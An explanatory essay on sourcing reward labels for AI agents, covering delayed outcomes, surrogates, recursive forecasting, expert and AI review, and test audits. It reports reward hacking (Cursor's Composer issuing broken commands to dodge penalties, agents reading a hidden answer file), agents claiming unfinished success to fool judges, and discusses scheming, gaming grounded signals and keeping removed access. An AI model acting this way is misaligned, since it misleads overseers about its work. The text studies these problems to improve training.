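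Training can make use of noisy rewards, but this much luck would test how much noise it can tolerate. Here $J$, the share of the reward difference that survives random errors, would be only 0.1, half its value in the experiment where a model still learned well from reversed rewards. Luck does have one advantage over a grader's blind spot, because an agent can't learn to produce good luck.

Then the developer has to decide which actions deserve the credit. Usually each episode gets a single reward, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes. A verdict three months later would then reinforce or discourage several hundred actions equally, and it would also reflect whatever the shop's engineers changed in the meantime. Detailed records make it easier to assign credit. If a complaint names the product and the time, an engineer can trace the wrong price to the line of code that failed to clear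 it. But that takes an expert's time, which the owners had hoped to save by waiting.

### Early measurements that stand in for late ones

Medical researchers have long faced the same wait. A trial that counts deaths can take years, so they often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement expected to predict the final outcome. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in 1989. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Apart from requiring that $S$ predict $T$, the main condition is

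$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the true outcome. The treatment must affect the true outcome only through the surrogate. A strong correlation between $S$ and $T$ isn't enough, because the treatment might also affect the outcome in other ways.

In heart medicine, drugs that improved a surrogate measure more than doubled the death rate. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported that 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743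 on a placebo.

Economists often combine several early measurements, because together they may capture ways a treatment affects the late outcome that each one misses. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang call the combination a surrogate index. They use older data that include both the early measurements and the late outcome to estimate how to predict the outcome from the measurements. They then apply the prediction to everyone in a new experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. In a Californian job-training programme, a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the early measurements together capture the whole effect, and that the old relationship still holds in the new experiment.

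The shop could build such an index from the error logs, complaints and emergency fixes in each cache's first two weeks. If its older data come from caches that people wrote, the index may not fit an agent's caches, which may fail in different ways. Training makes this worse because it rewards any change that raises the index, including changes that don't help the shop three months later. A surrogate that satisfied Prentice's condition before training may violate it afterwards.

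*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The signals include whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. They usually arrive within an hour, and Cursor can release an updated model every five hours. In a randomised comparison, edits persisted 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

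The model also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor was discarding episodes with a broken command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. They could notice such problems much faster than the shop could, because thousands of users were reacting to every version.

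Faster outcomes also keep training data current. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version on reactions to that same version, because older data make training less stable and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. With a release every five hours, an outcome that takes three months would arrive more than 400 versions late. Users of Cursor's autocomplete feature, by contrast, accept or reject each suggestion on the spot, though an accepted suggestion may still contain a bug. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

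### What users' replies can label

The Qwen Team tried a slower and richer signal in *The Verification Horizon*. It collected 125,528 work sessions in which senior software engineers at its own company used a coding assistant. The engineers didn't score the answers, but their next message often showed what they thought of the last one. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, and repeating a request in other words usually means the assistant misunderstood it.

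A language model read each user reply and labelled the assistant's previous answer positive, neutral or negative. It had to cite the user's words as evidence, choose neutral when in doubt, and record separately whether any complaint was fair. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next job without praising the assistant. Someone who has not yet noticed a bug also moves on, so a neutral label is weak evidence of the outcome three months later.

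The team compared several ways of using these labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sessions, which ignored the labels, averaged 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Leaving out the rejected answers lowered the average to 37.2%, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%, so rejected answers evidently contain much that is worth learning. The best method made rejected answers less likely and approved ones more likely, while still using neutral answers as ordinary examples. It scored 59.8% on one of the three benchmarks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%.

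These gains show that users' reactions contain useful information that ordinary fine-tuning misses. But most of the benchmarks grade code with tests, so the gains don't show that the reactions predict late outcomes. A study that followed the engineers' code for several months could measure that directly. For the shop, the owner's reaction on the first day would probably reveal a misunderstood request but not the sale price that never expires.

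### Recursive forecasting

Developers could also ask a capable model to forecast the late outcome, instead of relying on a surrogate's relationship to it in old data. But if they reward long-range forecasts before the outcome arrives, they have to judge them by how convincing they look, and the model may learn to write polished reasoning instead of trying to be right. In *Recursive forecasting*, an essay for Redwood Research, Arun proposes a chain of shorter forecasts, each of which predicts the next.

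His example is an election on 7 November. On 7 August, the developers ask the model what it will predict in September about its own October forecast. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast in October, and they score the August answer against the new one. On 7 October, they ask directly who will win and score the September answer. After the election, they score the October answer against the result. If the model gives a candidate a 55%, 60% and 70% chance on the three dates and the candidate wins, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.09.

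Each answer gets its reward within about a month, but the whole chain depends on the final result. In October, the model does best by giving its honest estimate. In September, its best prediction of the October answer is its current estimate of the election, because the October answer should be honest. The same reasoning applies in August. A model that optimizes only for near-term reward therefore has an incentive to forecast well three months ahead.

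The scheme resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. A program that uses this method keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from state $s$. After it moves to the next state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it adjusts the earlier estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the election example, $V(s)$ is the August forecast, $V(s')$ is the September one, $r$ is zero because nothing has been decided yet, and $\gamma$ is 1. People normally use temporal difference learning to make a program better at predicting. Arun mainly wants honest answers from a model that can already predict well, so explaining the scheme to the model might be enough, provided the model believes the developers will carry it out.

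The chain is only as good as the measurement at its end. Without that measurement, the model could give any answers that are consistent with one another. If AI systems can tamper with the measurement, the best forecast is one that predicts the false reading. A weak measurement can also mislead without tampering. Suppose developers ask which method will best detect misaligned models, but they measure success on models they deliberately misaligned. The forecaster then scores highest by recommending the method that will do best on those models, even if it fails on real cases.

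Any forecast that people act on can also cause the result it predicts. If the shop's engineers hear that a cache will probably fail, they may stop maintaining it, which causes it to fail.

Biases can build up along the chain. Suppose a bias toward optimism adds five percentage points to each of the model's answers, and the model predicts that its later answers will be optimistic too. October's forecast is then five points too high, September's ten and August's fifteen. The bias grows linearly like this under the squared-error score, but would grow exponentially under a logarithmic score. Training on the chain counteracts the bias, because each answer that overshoots the next one loses reward.

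Arun also warns against using these forecasts as a training target for another model, which is the use a developer short of labels would find most tempting. If the shop's owners got a three-month forecast on the day the agent finished and used it as the agent's reward, the agent would learn to write caches with good forecasts, perhaps by interfering with the future measurements that the forecaster is predicting. It seems safer to use the forecasts to decide which caches an engineer should check. Arun's essay proposes the method but reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how accurate the labels would be.

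### The dispute over grounded rewards

Some researchers want outcomes to replace human judgement much more widely. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Both have since started companies. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was worth $5 billion by September. Sutton's Oak Lab, which he discusses in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build agents that never stop learning.

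They argue that an expert who scores a plan before anyone tries it can reward only what the expert already recognises as good, so the agent can't discover a strategy that people undervalue. A grounded reward measures the plan's results, though people can still supply it. For example, a user who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good has given a grounded reward, unlike an expert who approves the recipe after reading it. Profits, error rates, exam results and energy use could also serve as grounded rewards.

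Silver and Sutton accept that optimizing a single number would serve a user poorly. They suggest a second learning system that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the system would change the combination. They say this could correct a bad reward gradually, before it did great damage, though they don't promise perfect alignment. They also see a safety benefit in slow outcomes. A drug trial takes time however clever the agent is, and such waits may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

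Steven Byrnes responded in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent can game any of these signals. It could raise a step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, improve an exam result by bribing the examiner, or pressure the user into expressing satisfaction. Letting a second system choose among a hundred signals doesn't help if a powerful agent can exploit every combination of them. He also doesn't think developers can rely on fixing problems as they appear, since a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the fix and hide its intentions.

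Cursor's experience partly supports both sides. Jackson and colleagues say that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is the gradual correction Silver and Sutton hope for. But the model gamed a grounded signal twice, and the correction depended on people noticing. Byrnes expects this cycle of finding and fixing faults to keep working on language models like OpenAI's o3, but he worries about future agents that can plan around their developers.

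Byrnes considers a remedy relevant to any scheme with delayed labels, which is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. He thinks this would give the agent less reason to seek power over its user, but would also sacrifice the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

### Whether later rewards teach longer aims

Waiting three months for a label may therefore affect which goals the model learns. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training directly pressures a model to optimise for consequences. Training can't penalise a model for ignoring events that never affect its updates, so in a six-month training run this period can't exceed six months, and it is often far shorter.

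With a three-month label, training depends on what happens in the months after the agent finishes, whereas the shop's grader scores a cache the same day. A model that ignores those months will tend to score lower. The owners want this effect because they care about maintainable code. But training also rewards ways of improving the three-month result that they would hate, such as making the error log omit certain failures. The longer wait gives a reward-seeker a reason to plan three months ahead and more time in which its plan can work.

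Whether the agent can affect the result during the wait matters more than how long the wait is. A reader of Carlsmith's account suggested defining the episode to include everything through which an action can affect its reward. On that definition, FutureWorld's overnight wait adds almost nothing to the episode, because an agent that only forecasts the temperature in Dallas can't change it. The wait could add more if the same agent could also act between the forecast and the result.

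Byrnes's point that short-term rewards can produce long-term aims applies here too. In an example from Carlsmith, a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might learn the aim of collecting coins for ever, since that could earn the same reward as aiming to collect them for only ten minutes. Rewarding a model soon after it acts can even favour long-term aims. If a company immediately rewards decisions that look good for its long-term profit, and judges them accurately, a model might score highest by actually pursuing long-term profit.

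Developers can also misjudge where one episode ends and the next begins. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can take one point today or give its successor ten points tomorrow. Simple agents trained with policy gradients took the point, as expected if each day were a separate episode. Some agents trained with Q-learning gave up the point almost 90% of the time, even though the method was supposed to ignore later days. These were small agents in a toy game, and Carlsmith calls his understanding of the mechanism hazy, so he recommends testing each training process instead of relying on the label "episode".

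The shop would have good reason to run such a test. If its agent starts a new job every week and each job's reward depends on the following three months, about a dozen of these reward periods overlap at any time. Training could then favour an agent that uses one job to make its later jobs easier, perhaps by leaving itself helpful notes or keeping access that the engineers meant to remove.

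## Paying experts to review the work

An engineer who reviews the new cache code on the day the agent finishes could catch the never-expiring sale price before any customer sees it. Expert review avoids the three-month wait and can also catch problems that would not appear in an error log for years, such as code that works but that nobody else can safely change. But the owners have to rely on the engineer's prediction of how the code will behave, and they have to pay for each review.

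### How a careful audit works

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in enough detail to work out its price. The researchers wanted to know how well AI models can judge computer-use agents, which operate a computer or phone by clicking, typing and sometimes running commands. To find out, they needed verdicts more reliable than the models' own.

The team wrote about 1,500 instructions for the agents. A second person checked each one and removed any that were ambiguous or impossible, which left about 800. Agents from four model families then carried out the instructions in web browsers and on Windows, Ubuntu and Android. An automatic filter discarded episodes spoiled by network failures or blocked websites, leaving 1,128.

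Six graduate students in computer science labelled the episodes after trying out the applications themselves. For each episode, an annotator went through every screenshot and action and all of the agent's written reasoning, chose "success" or "fail", and wrote down why. The written reasons discouraged snap judgements and gave senior reviewers something to examine in a dispute. An answer that the agent had not found or checked on the computer counted as a fail, even if it was correct. By the same rule, the shop's engineer would fail an agent that reported a 40% speed-up without measuring it, even if the number turned out to be right. The label therefore depends less on luck than a three-month outcome does.

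Three annotators judged each episode independently, and all three agreed on 75% of them. The other 282 episodes went to two senior reviewers, who examined and discussed each one together until they reached a verdict. The team also discarded 109 episodes with quality problems. The final set of 1,019 episodes has 440 successes and 579 failures.

The 75% gives a rough idea of how reliable one annotator is. If every episode has one right verdict and each annotator errs independently at the same rate $e$, all three agree when all are right or all are wrong:

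$$(1-e)^3 + e^3 = 0.75$$

This gives an error rate of about 9% for a single reading and about 2.4% for a majority of three. The real figure for a majority is probably higher, because all the annotators can misjudge the same episode. While assembling a subset of hard cases, the team re-examined 373 episodes, mostly ones on which the annotators had split, and found that 18 (5%) still had the wrong label. The team did not re-examine most of the episodes with unanimous verdicts, so a failed run that all three annotators judged a success could still be labeled as one.

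The three readings, the senior review and the re-examination took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes per final label. A single reading can't have taken more than about 14 minutes on average. The 800 hours don't include writing the instructions or setting up the computers.

### From a thousand labels to a hundred thousand

The team also wanted to train a cheap AI judge, and used nearly 100,000 labelled samples to do it. At 47 minutes each, labelling them all by hand would have taken about 78,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for all nine of the project's annotators and reviewers. The true figure would be somewhat lower because several samples can concern the same episode, but Sun and colleagues still considered it far beyond an academic budget. They used AI judges to label the samples instead, after measuring how reliable those judges were.

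They tested 27 models on the 1,019 episodes. Each model received the instruction, the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human label most often, at 89.7%, and the weakest model matched it 69.4% of the time. The best AI judges were therefore about as accurate as a single annotator is estimated to be, and much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the whole set for about $100, or 10 cents an episode. The human labels are better mainly because three people read each episode and senior reviewers settled the disputes.

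On the hard subset of 284 episodes, accuracy fell to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, and to 52% for the average judge. Since 70% of these episodes are failures, a judge that marked every episode a failure would have matched Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the annotators had also disagreed on most of these episodes, and a single person would have done badly on them too.

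The direction of the errors matters more for training. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. On the hard subset, Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, caught only 1.5% of the failures. GPT-5.2 caught 77%, but it also rejected 70% of the successes.

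Sun and colleagues traced this leniency to the agent's own account of its work. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the judge's input changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%, about as many as running the same judge twice with some randomness. A judge that relies on the agent's account will tend to pass a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. In training, an agent could learn to make that claim whether or not it had finished the task.

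For the large training set, the team kept only the roughly 85% of episodes on which several strong judges agreed almost unanimously about the verdict. This removes many doubtful labels but not the judges' shared mistakes, and the judges tended to err on the same episodes. A majority vote among the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best one alone. The larger of the two models the team trained on these labels reached 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard subset. That is good for a model that costs 30 to 60 times less to run than the leading judges, but it is no better than the judges that produced its training labels.

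### The price of professional review

A person with some training can check whether an agent saved a file in the right folder, but checking a legal memo or an architect's drawings takes someone who does that work for a living. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a deliverable. At the median wage for each occupation, the task cost $361 and the review $86, or about a quarter as much. The 109 minutes cover only an expert's first review of each task, and later reviews of the same task should be faster because the expert already knows the background files.

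In training, a model usually makes many attempts at the same task, so the cost of the human version used for comparison is spread over many labels. If 100 attempts share one human version, it adds less than $4 to the price of each label.

Reviews can also be much quicker. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and video games, that had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. The researchers asked for one overall verdict because, when they tried detailed checklists, work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

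These projects were about four times as long as the *GDPval* tasks, yet evaluators reviewed them nearly ten times as fast, probably mainly because most of the work was obviously bad. In October 2025 the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to the required standard, and the failures included corrupt files and an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. An evaluator can reject such work immediately, but has to keep looking for faults before accepting good work, so reviewing the same project will take longer as agents improve.

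Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) paid for a much slower review in *EuroExec*. They recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Six leading models answered each question at length. Two experts independently scored every answer on five qualities, checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranked it against the others. Each expert took about five hours to review a set of six answers, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

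The table compares the four projects, with every price calculated at the *GDPval* rate of $86 for 109 minutes, about $47 an hour.

| Project | Readings per label | Total time per label | Price per label | Price of 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remote Labor Index* | 3 | 34 minutes | $27 | $2.7 million |
| *OSReward* | 3, plus senior review of disputes | 47 minutes | $37 | $3.7 million |
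| *EuroExec* | 2 | 100 minutes | $79 | $7.9 million |
| *GDPval* | 3 | 5 hours 27 minutes | $258 | $25.8 million |

The *GDPval* row is an upper estimate because it treats every reading as a first reading. The prices exclude recruitment, training and the cost of producing the work.

The hourly rate is the least certain part of the cost, and a developer can halve or double the price of a label by changing who counts as an expert. OpenAI notes that median wages probably understate what its experts would charge, since they averaged 14 years of experience. The freelancers in the *Remote Labor Index* had earned an average of $633 for 28.9 hours' work, or about $22 an hour. Arnal and colleagues paid a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in each expert's country. At $120 an hour, the rate for the shop's engineers in the earlier example, even 47 minutes costs $94.

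In software, there is good evidence that experts find faults that tests miss. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. In a smaller 2025 study, METR's own staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but the staff considered none of it ready to merge. The staff were harsher than the maintainers, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and 18 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

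Experts can also notice faults that an AI judge mistakes for good practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a service that reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under load. An AI judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the expert score was 1. In another case, the code silently discarded every error, which the judge praised as defensive programming.

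### How often experts disagree

OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the *GDPval* experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to rate their own output too highly. This would make the grader least reliable on the models OpenAI most wanted to train. The experts also agreed less often about strong models than about weak ones.

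When other experts re-rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of the ratings. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Reviewers did not see which model had produced each deliverable, but Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The evaluators in the *Remote Labor Index* agreed 94.4% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. As in *BIABench*, nearly all the verdicts were the same, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time. When the evaluators instead chose which of two AI deliverables was closer to completing the project, or called it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They rarely chose opposite winners, so most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was big enough to count. Mazeika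 and colleagues expect agreement on accept-or-reject verdicts to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

Reviewers disagreed more in *EuroExec*, although they had five hours and detailed instructions. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between two experts' preference rankings was 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, they put a given pair of answers in the same order about two-thirds of the time. Experts agreed more when they used a checklist. The correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the five general qualities. The shop's owners would get more consistent labels by asking whether prices change when a sale ends than by asking for a robustness score out of five.

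Averages over many answers were much more stable. About 100 questions were enough to rank the six models with statistical reliability, and the strictest and most lenient reviewers ranked them similarly. Disagreement between reviewers therefore matters much less when comparing models than when rewarding a particular episode, which has only two reviewers.

An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.51. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact, because the AI judge exaggerated the differences between the best and worst models. But Kendall's correlation depends only on the order of the answers, so exaggeration alone can't explain the result. More likely, the AI judge is more consistent than any one person and so comes closer to the experts' average opinion. That would make it useful for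 ranking models, but it could still miss the same things as other AI judges, as the judges in *OSReward* did.

Reviewers can also tire or start approving work out of habit during long jobs, as the rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* suggest. A developer who needs thousands of labels from a small group should therefore occasionally slip in episodes with known faults to check whether the reviewers still catch them.

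### Wrong answer keys

An answer key is an expert judgement made in advance, and it can be wrong too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks, matching each problem to someone who knew the subfield. Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, only 19 were real. In 95 cases an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 194 the question or its reference answer was faulty.

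On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, where faulty answer keys are more common, so these figures don't show that most keys are wrong. But on a benchmark of condensed-matter physics written by researchers in the field, they checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one. Many of the faults were missing assumptions. For example, a question in another benchmark asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining the quantities in the formula, and two common conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. The specialist who wrote it presumably used one convention so often that it seemed too obvious to state.

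Corrections of this kind raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the condensed-matter questions from 61% to 87%. A model trained on the original answer key would have lost reward for many correct answers.

An expert's correct verdict can still become a wrong label when software imports it. In one of Wahi's projects, lawyers had marked contract clauses that broke company rules. The program that imported their decisions looked for a particular phrase and recorded the clause as acceptable if the phrase was missing, even when the lawyer's comment described a violation. As a result, the contract checker's correct warnings about missing tax clauses were counted as mistakes, and an AI system that was rewriting the checker's instructions deleted the tax rules.

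Another faulty label in the same work helped reveal that some agents had found a file with the expected answers. The label required the checker to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, a result that honest analysis would not produce, but these agents passed the case. They scored 100% on those 47 cases with the file and 68.1% without it. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

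The shortage of expert time also leads people to replace expert labels with AI labels. Wahi needed quality scores for 54 folders of code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wahi adjusted a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that most of the "expert" labels came from a model, and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

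The mix of human and AI labels makes the results hard to interpret. After tuning on 15 folders, an AI judge matched the human scores exactly on 80% of them, but on all 54 it matched the reference scores only 52% of the time. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible, but errors in the 39 model-made labels could also have contributed. To check, the engineers would have to score at least some of those 39 folders themselves. A developer who mixes human and AI labels should therefore record the source of each label.

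### When models are better than their reviewers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. Each problem has a definite answer that would take an expert in the subfield up to about a day to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, each found a subtle error in the original solution, and the corrected solutions all matched GPT-6 Astra's answers.

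As in the earlier arithmetic about graders and reviewers, when a model is wrong less often than an expert, most of their disagreements come from the expert's errors. A developer who penalised the model for every disagreement would mostly be penalising correct work.

The experts were still useful, because they could recognise their own mistakes once they had a reason to look. Checking a disputed step is often easier than finding the whole solution, so a reviewer does not always have to be better than the model. But the researchers re-examined answers only where the model and the key disagreed. To catch mistakes the two share, a developer would also have to recheck some answers where they agree.

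More specialised work has fewer suitable reviewers. Ansari and colleagues could check only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark, partly because they could not find experts in the remaining subfields. Chandra and colleagues estimate that few people could have solved one of their problems about black holes without AI, and that those people would have needed several days. Arnal and colleagues expect to have trouble adding new models to their comparison because they will lose access to the experts who judged the first six.

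Experts seem to keep their advantage longer where the work depends on judgement. In *EuroExec*, experts' own answers met the standard on 92.4% of a sample of 33 questions, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, managed 56.9% on the full set. The true gap is probably smaller, because the people who wrote the 33 answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the reviewers would look for. They had also rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until an AI model's answer missed enough of the requirements. But reviewers who did not know which answers were human ranked the human one first 74% of the time.

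Chandra and colleagues also report, from their own experience and not a test, that current agents calculate very well but are poor at choosing which problems are worth solving. Similarly, the shop's engineers may no longer be able to write a faster cache than the agent, but they know which parts of the shop will change next year and which mistakes its customers won't forgive.

That kind of knowledge comes from years of doing the work, and AI may make it harder to acquire. Supervisors used to give problems like those in *TheoPhysEval* to new researchers, who learned the methods and sometimes got a first publication from them. Chandra and colleagues think assigning such problems no longer makes sense, except as an exercise, when an agent can produce the answer for a few dollars. If fewer students learn to do these calculations, fewer people will be able to check them later.

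## Running tests and checking proofs by machine

A machine can check the new cache without an engineer reading it, provided someone has defined what to check. One way is to write tests, each covering one chosen case. The other is to prove that the code behaves correctly in every case covered by a specification, which is an exact statement of what the code must do.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 products and a sale on any of them can end at any minute of the week. That makes about 100 million combinations of product and time, and a test suite might try 1,000 of them. If a share $p$ of all prices is wrong, then $n$ randomly chosen tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

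$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 passed tests, the owners can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of prices are wrong. But a shop that displays a million prices a day could show almost 3,000 wrong ones. A proof would cover all 100 million combinations.

Neither method checks whether the engineer asked for the right thing. If the engineer forgets that sales end, neither the tests nor the specification will cover it, and a cache that keeps the sale price forever will pass both checks. Such mistakes are common, and researchers have recently measured how often they occur in tests.

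### How the SWE-Gym audit worked

Many of the coding tasks developers use for training come from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. Each task combines a bug report or request, called an issue, with the code as it stood at the time and the tests the project's programmers wrote for their fix. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. Before adding a task, developers usually confirm only that the old code fails the tests and the project's own fix passes them, so false fails and false passes remain possible.

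*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 such tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion (a single check, such as "the price equals 20") in the tests that a fix has to make pass. Each model judged whether a correct fix could fail the assertion because of something that neither the issue nor the existing code revealed.

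The researchers required more than a model's opinion as evidence of an error. When either model flagged an assertion, each model had to write a fix that followed the issue but differed from the project's own fix in the suspicious detail, and run the tests on it. The researchers recorded a false fail only if the tests rejected this alternative. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, the models also examined each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks. Running the code proves that the test depends on the detail, but a model still judges whether the alternative is a reasonable reading of the issue.

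Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. In about half of these, the tests required behaviour the issue had not asked for. Others required a particular function name or the exact wording of a message. For example, one issue asked for a warning about an outdated kind of input in pandas, a data-analysis library, but did not specify the warning's wording. The hidden test required the project's own sentence word for word. In one group of eight training attempts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Of the six that failed, four failed only that test.

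To measure false passes, the team collected 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests, written by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a fix as wrong only if both judges called it incorrect and a script demonstrated the fault. The script had to give the same result on the old code and the project's own fix, but a different result on the suspect fix, which meant the suspect fix had broken something that used to work. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing fixes were wrong. The evidence was inconclusive for another 37.3%.

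Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed with the flag on 33 of 45 assertions (73%). Of 15 fixes marked wrong, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. If the 73% rate held for all flagged assertions, about 40% of the tasks would have a faulty test instead of 55%. The true figure is probably higher, because faults are most common in tasks that the small model never solved, and the sample included only eight assertions from those tasks. The researchers agreed with the flag on all eight. The 26% could be too high or too low, since the rule also misses fixes that are merely incomplete.

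Repairing the tasks gave better evidence that the complaints were justified. Where possible, the team added the missing requirement to the issue and left the tests as they were. The small model then solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's score from zero to seven out of eight. The team removed the tasks it could not repair, which left 1,087.

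### What training on audited tasks changed

The team trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on 512 original tasks and three times on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. They then tested it on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that also come from GitHub projects.

| Training tasks | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
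| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks did not improve the model.

Developers often drop the tasks that a model never solves, but this doesn't replace an audit, because it keeps every faulty task that the model sometimes solves. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. The never-solved tasks did little harm, though, because the training method compares attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing when every attempt scores zero. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the comparisons it learned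 from.

The last row of the table concerns false passes. Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong fixes into 493 new tests on 143 of the 512 tasks. These caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes, and adding them had no detectable effect on either benchmark. The model also hardly adapted to them, passing them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in two runs than a model trained without them. False passes could still be harmful, because about three-quarters of them still earned full reward. The benchmarks' own tests accept false passes too, so a model that wrote fewer of them would not get a higher score.

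Three runs of one small model are modest evidence for a gain of two or three points. The results of the audited and original runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run gained more than every original run on the average of the two. The audited set also contained different tasks, so the gain could come from removing faulty rewards or from including hard tasks that a model could solve.

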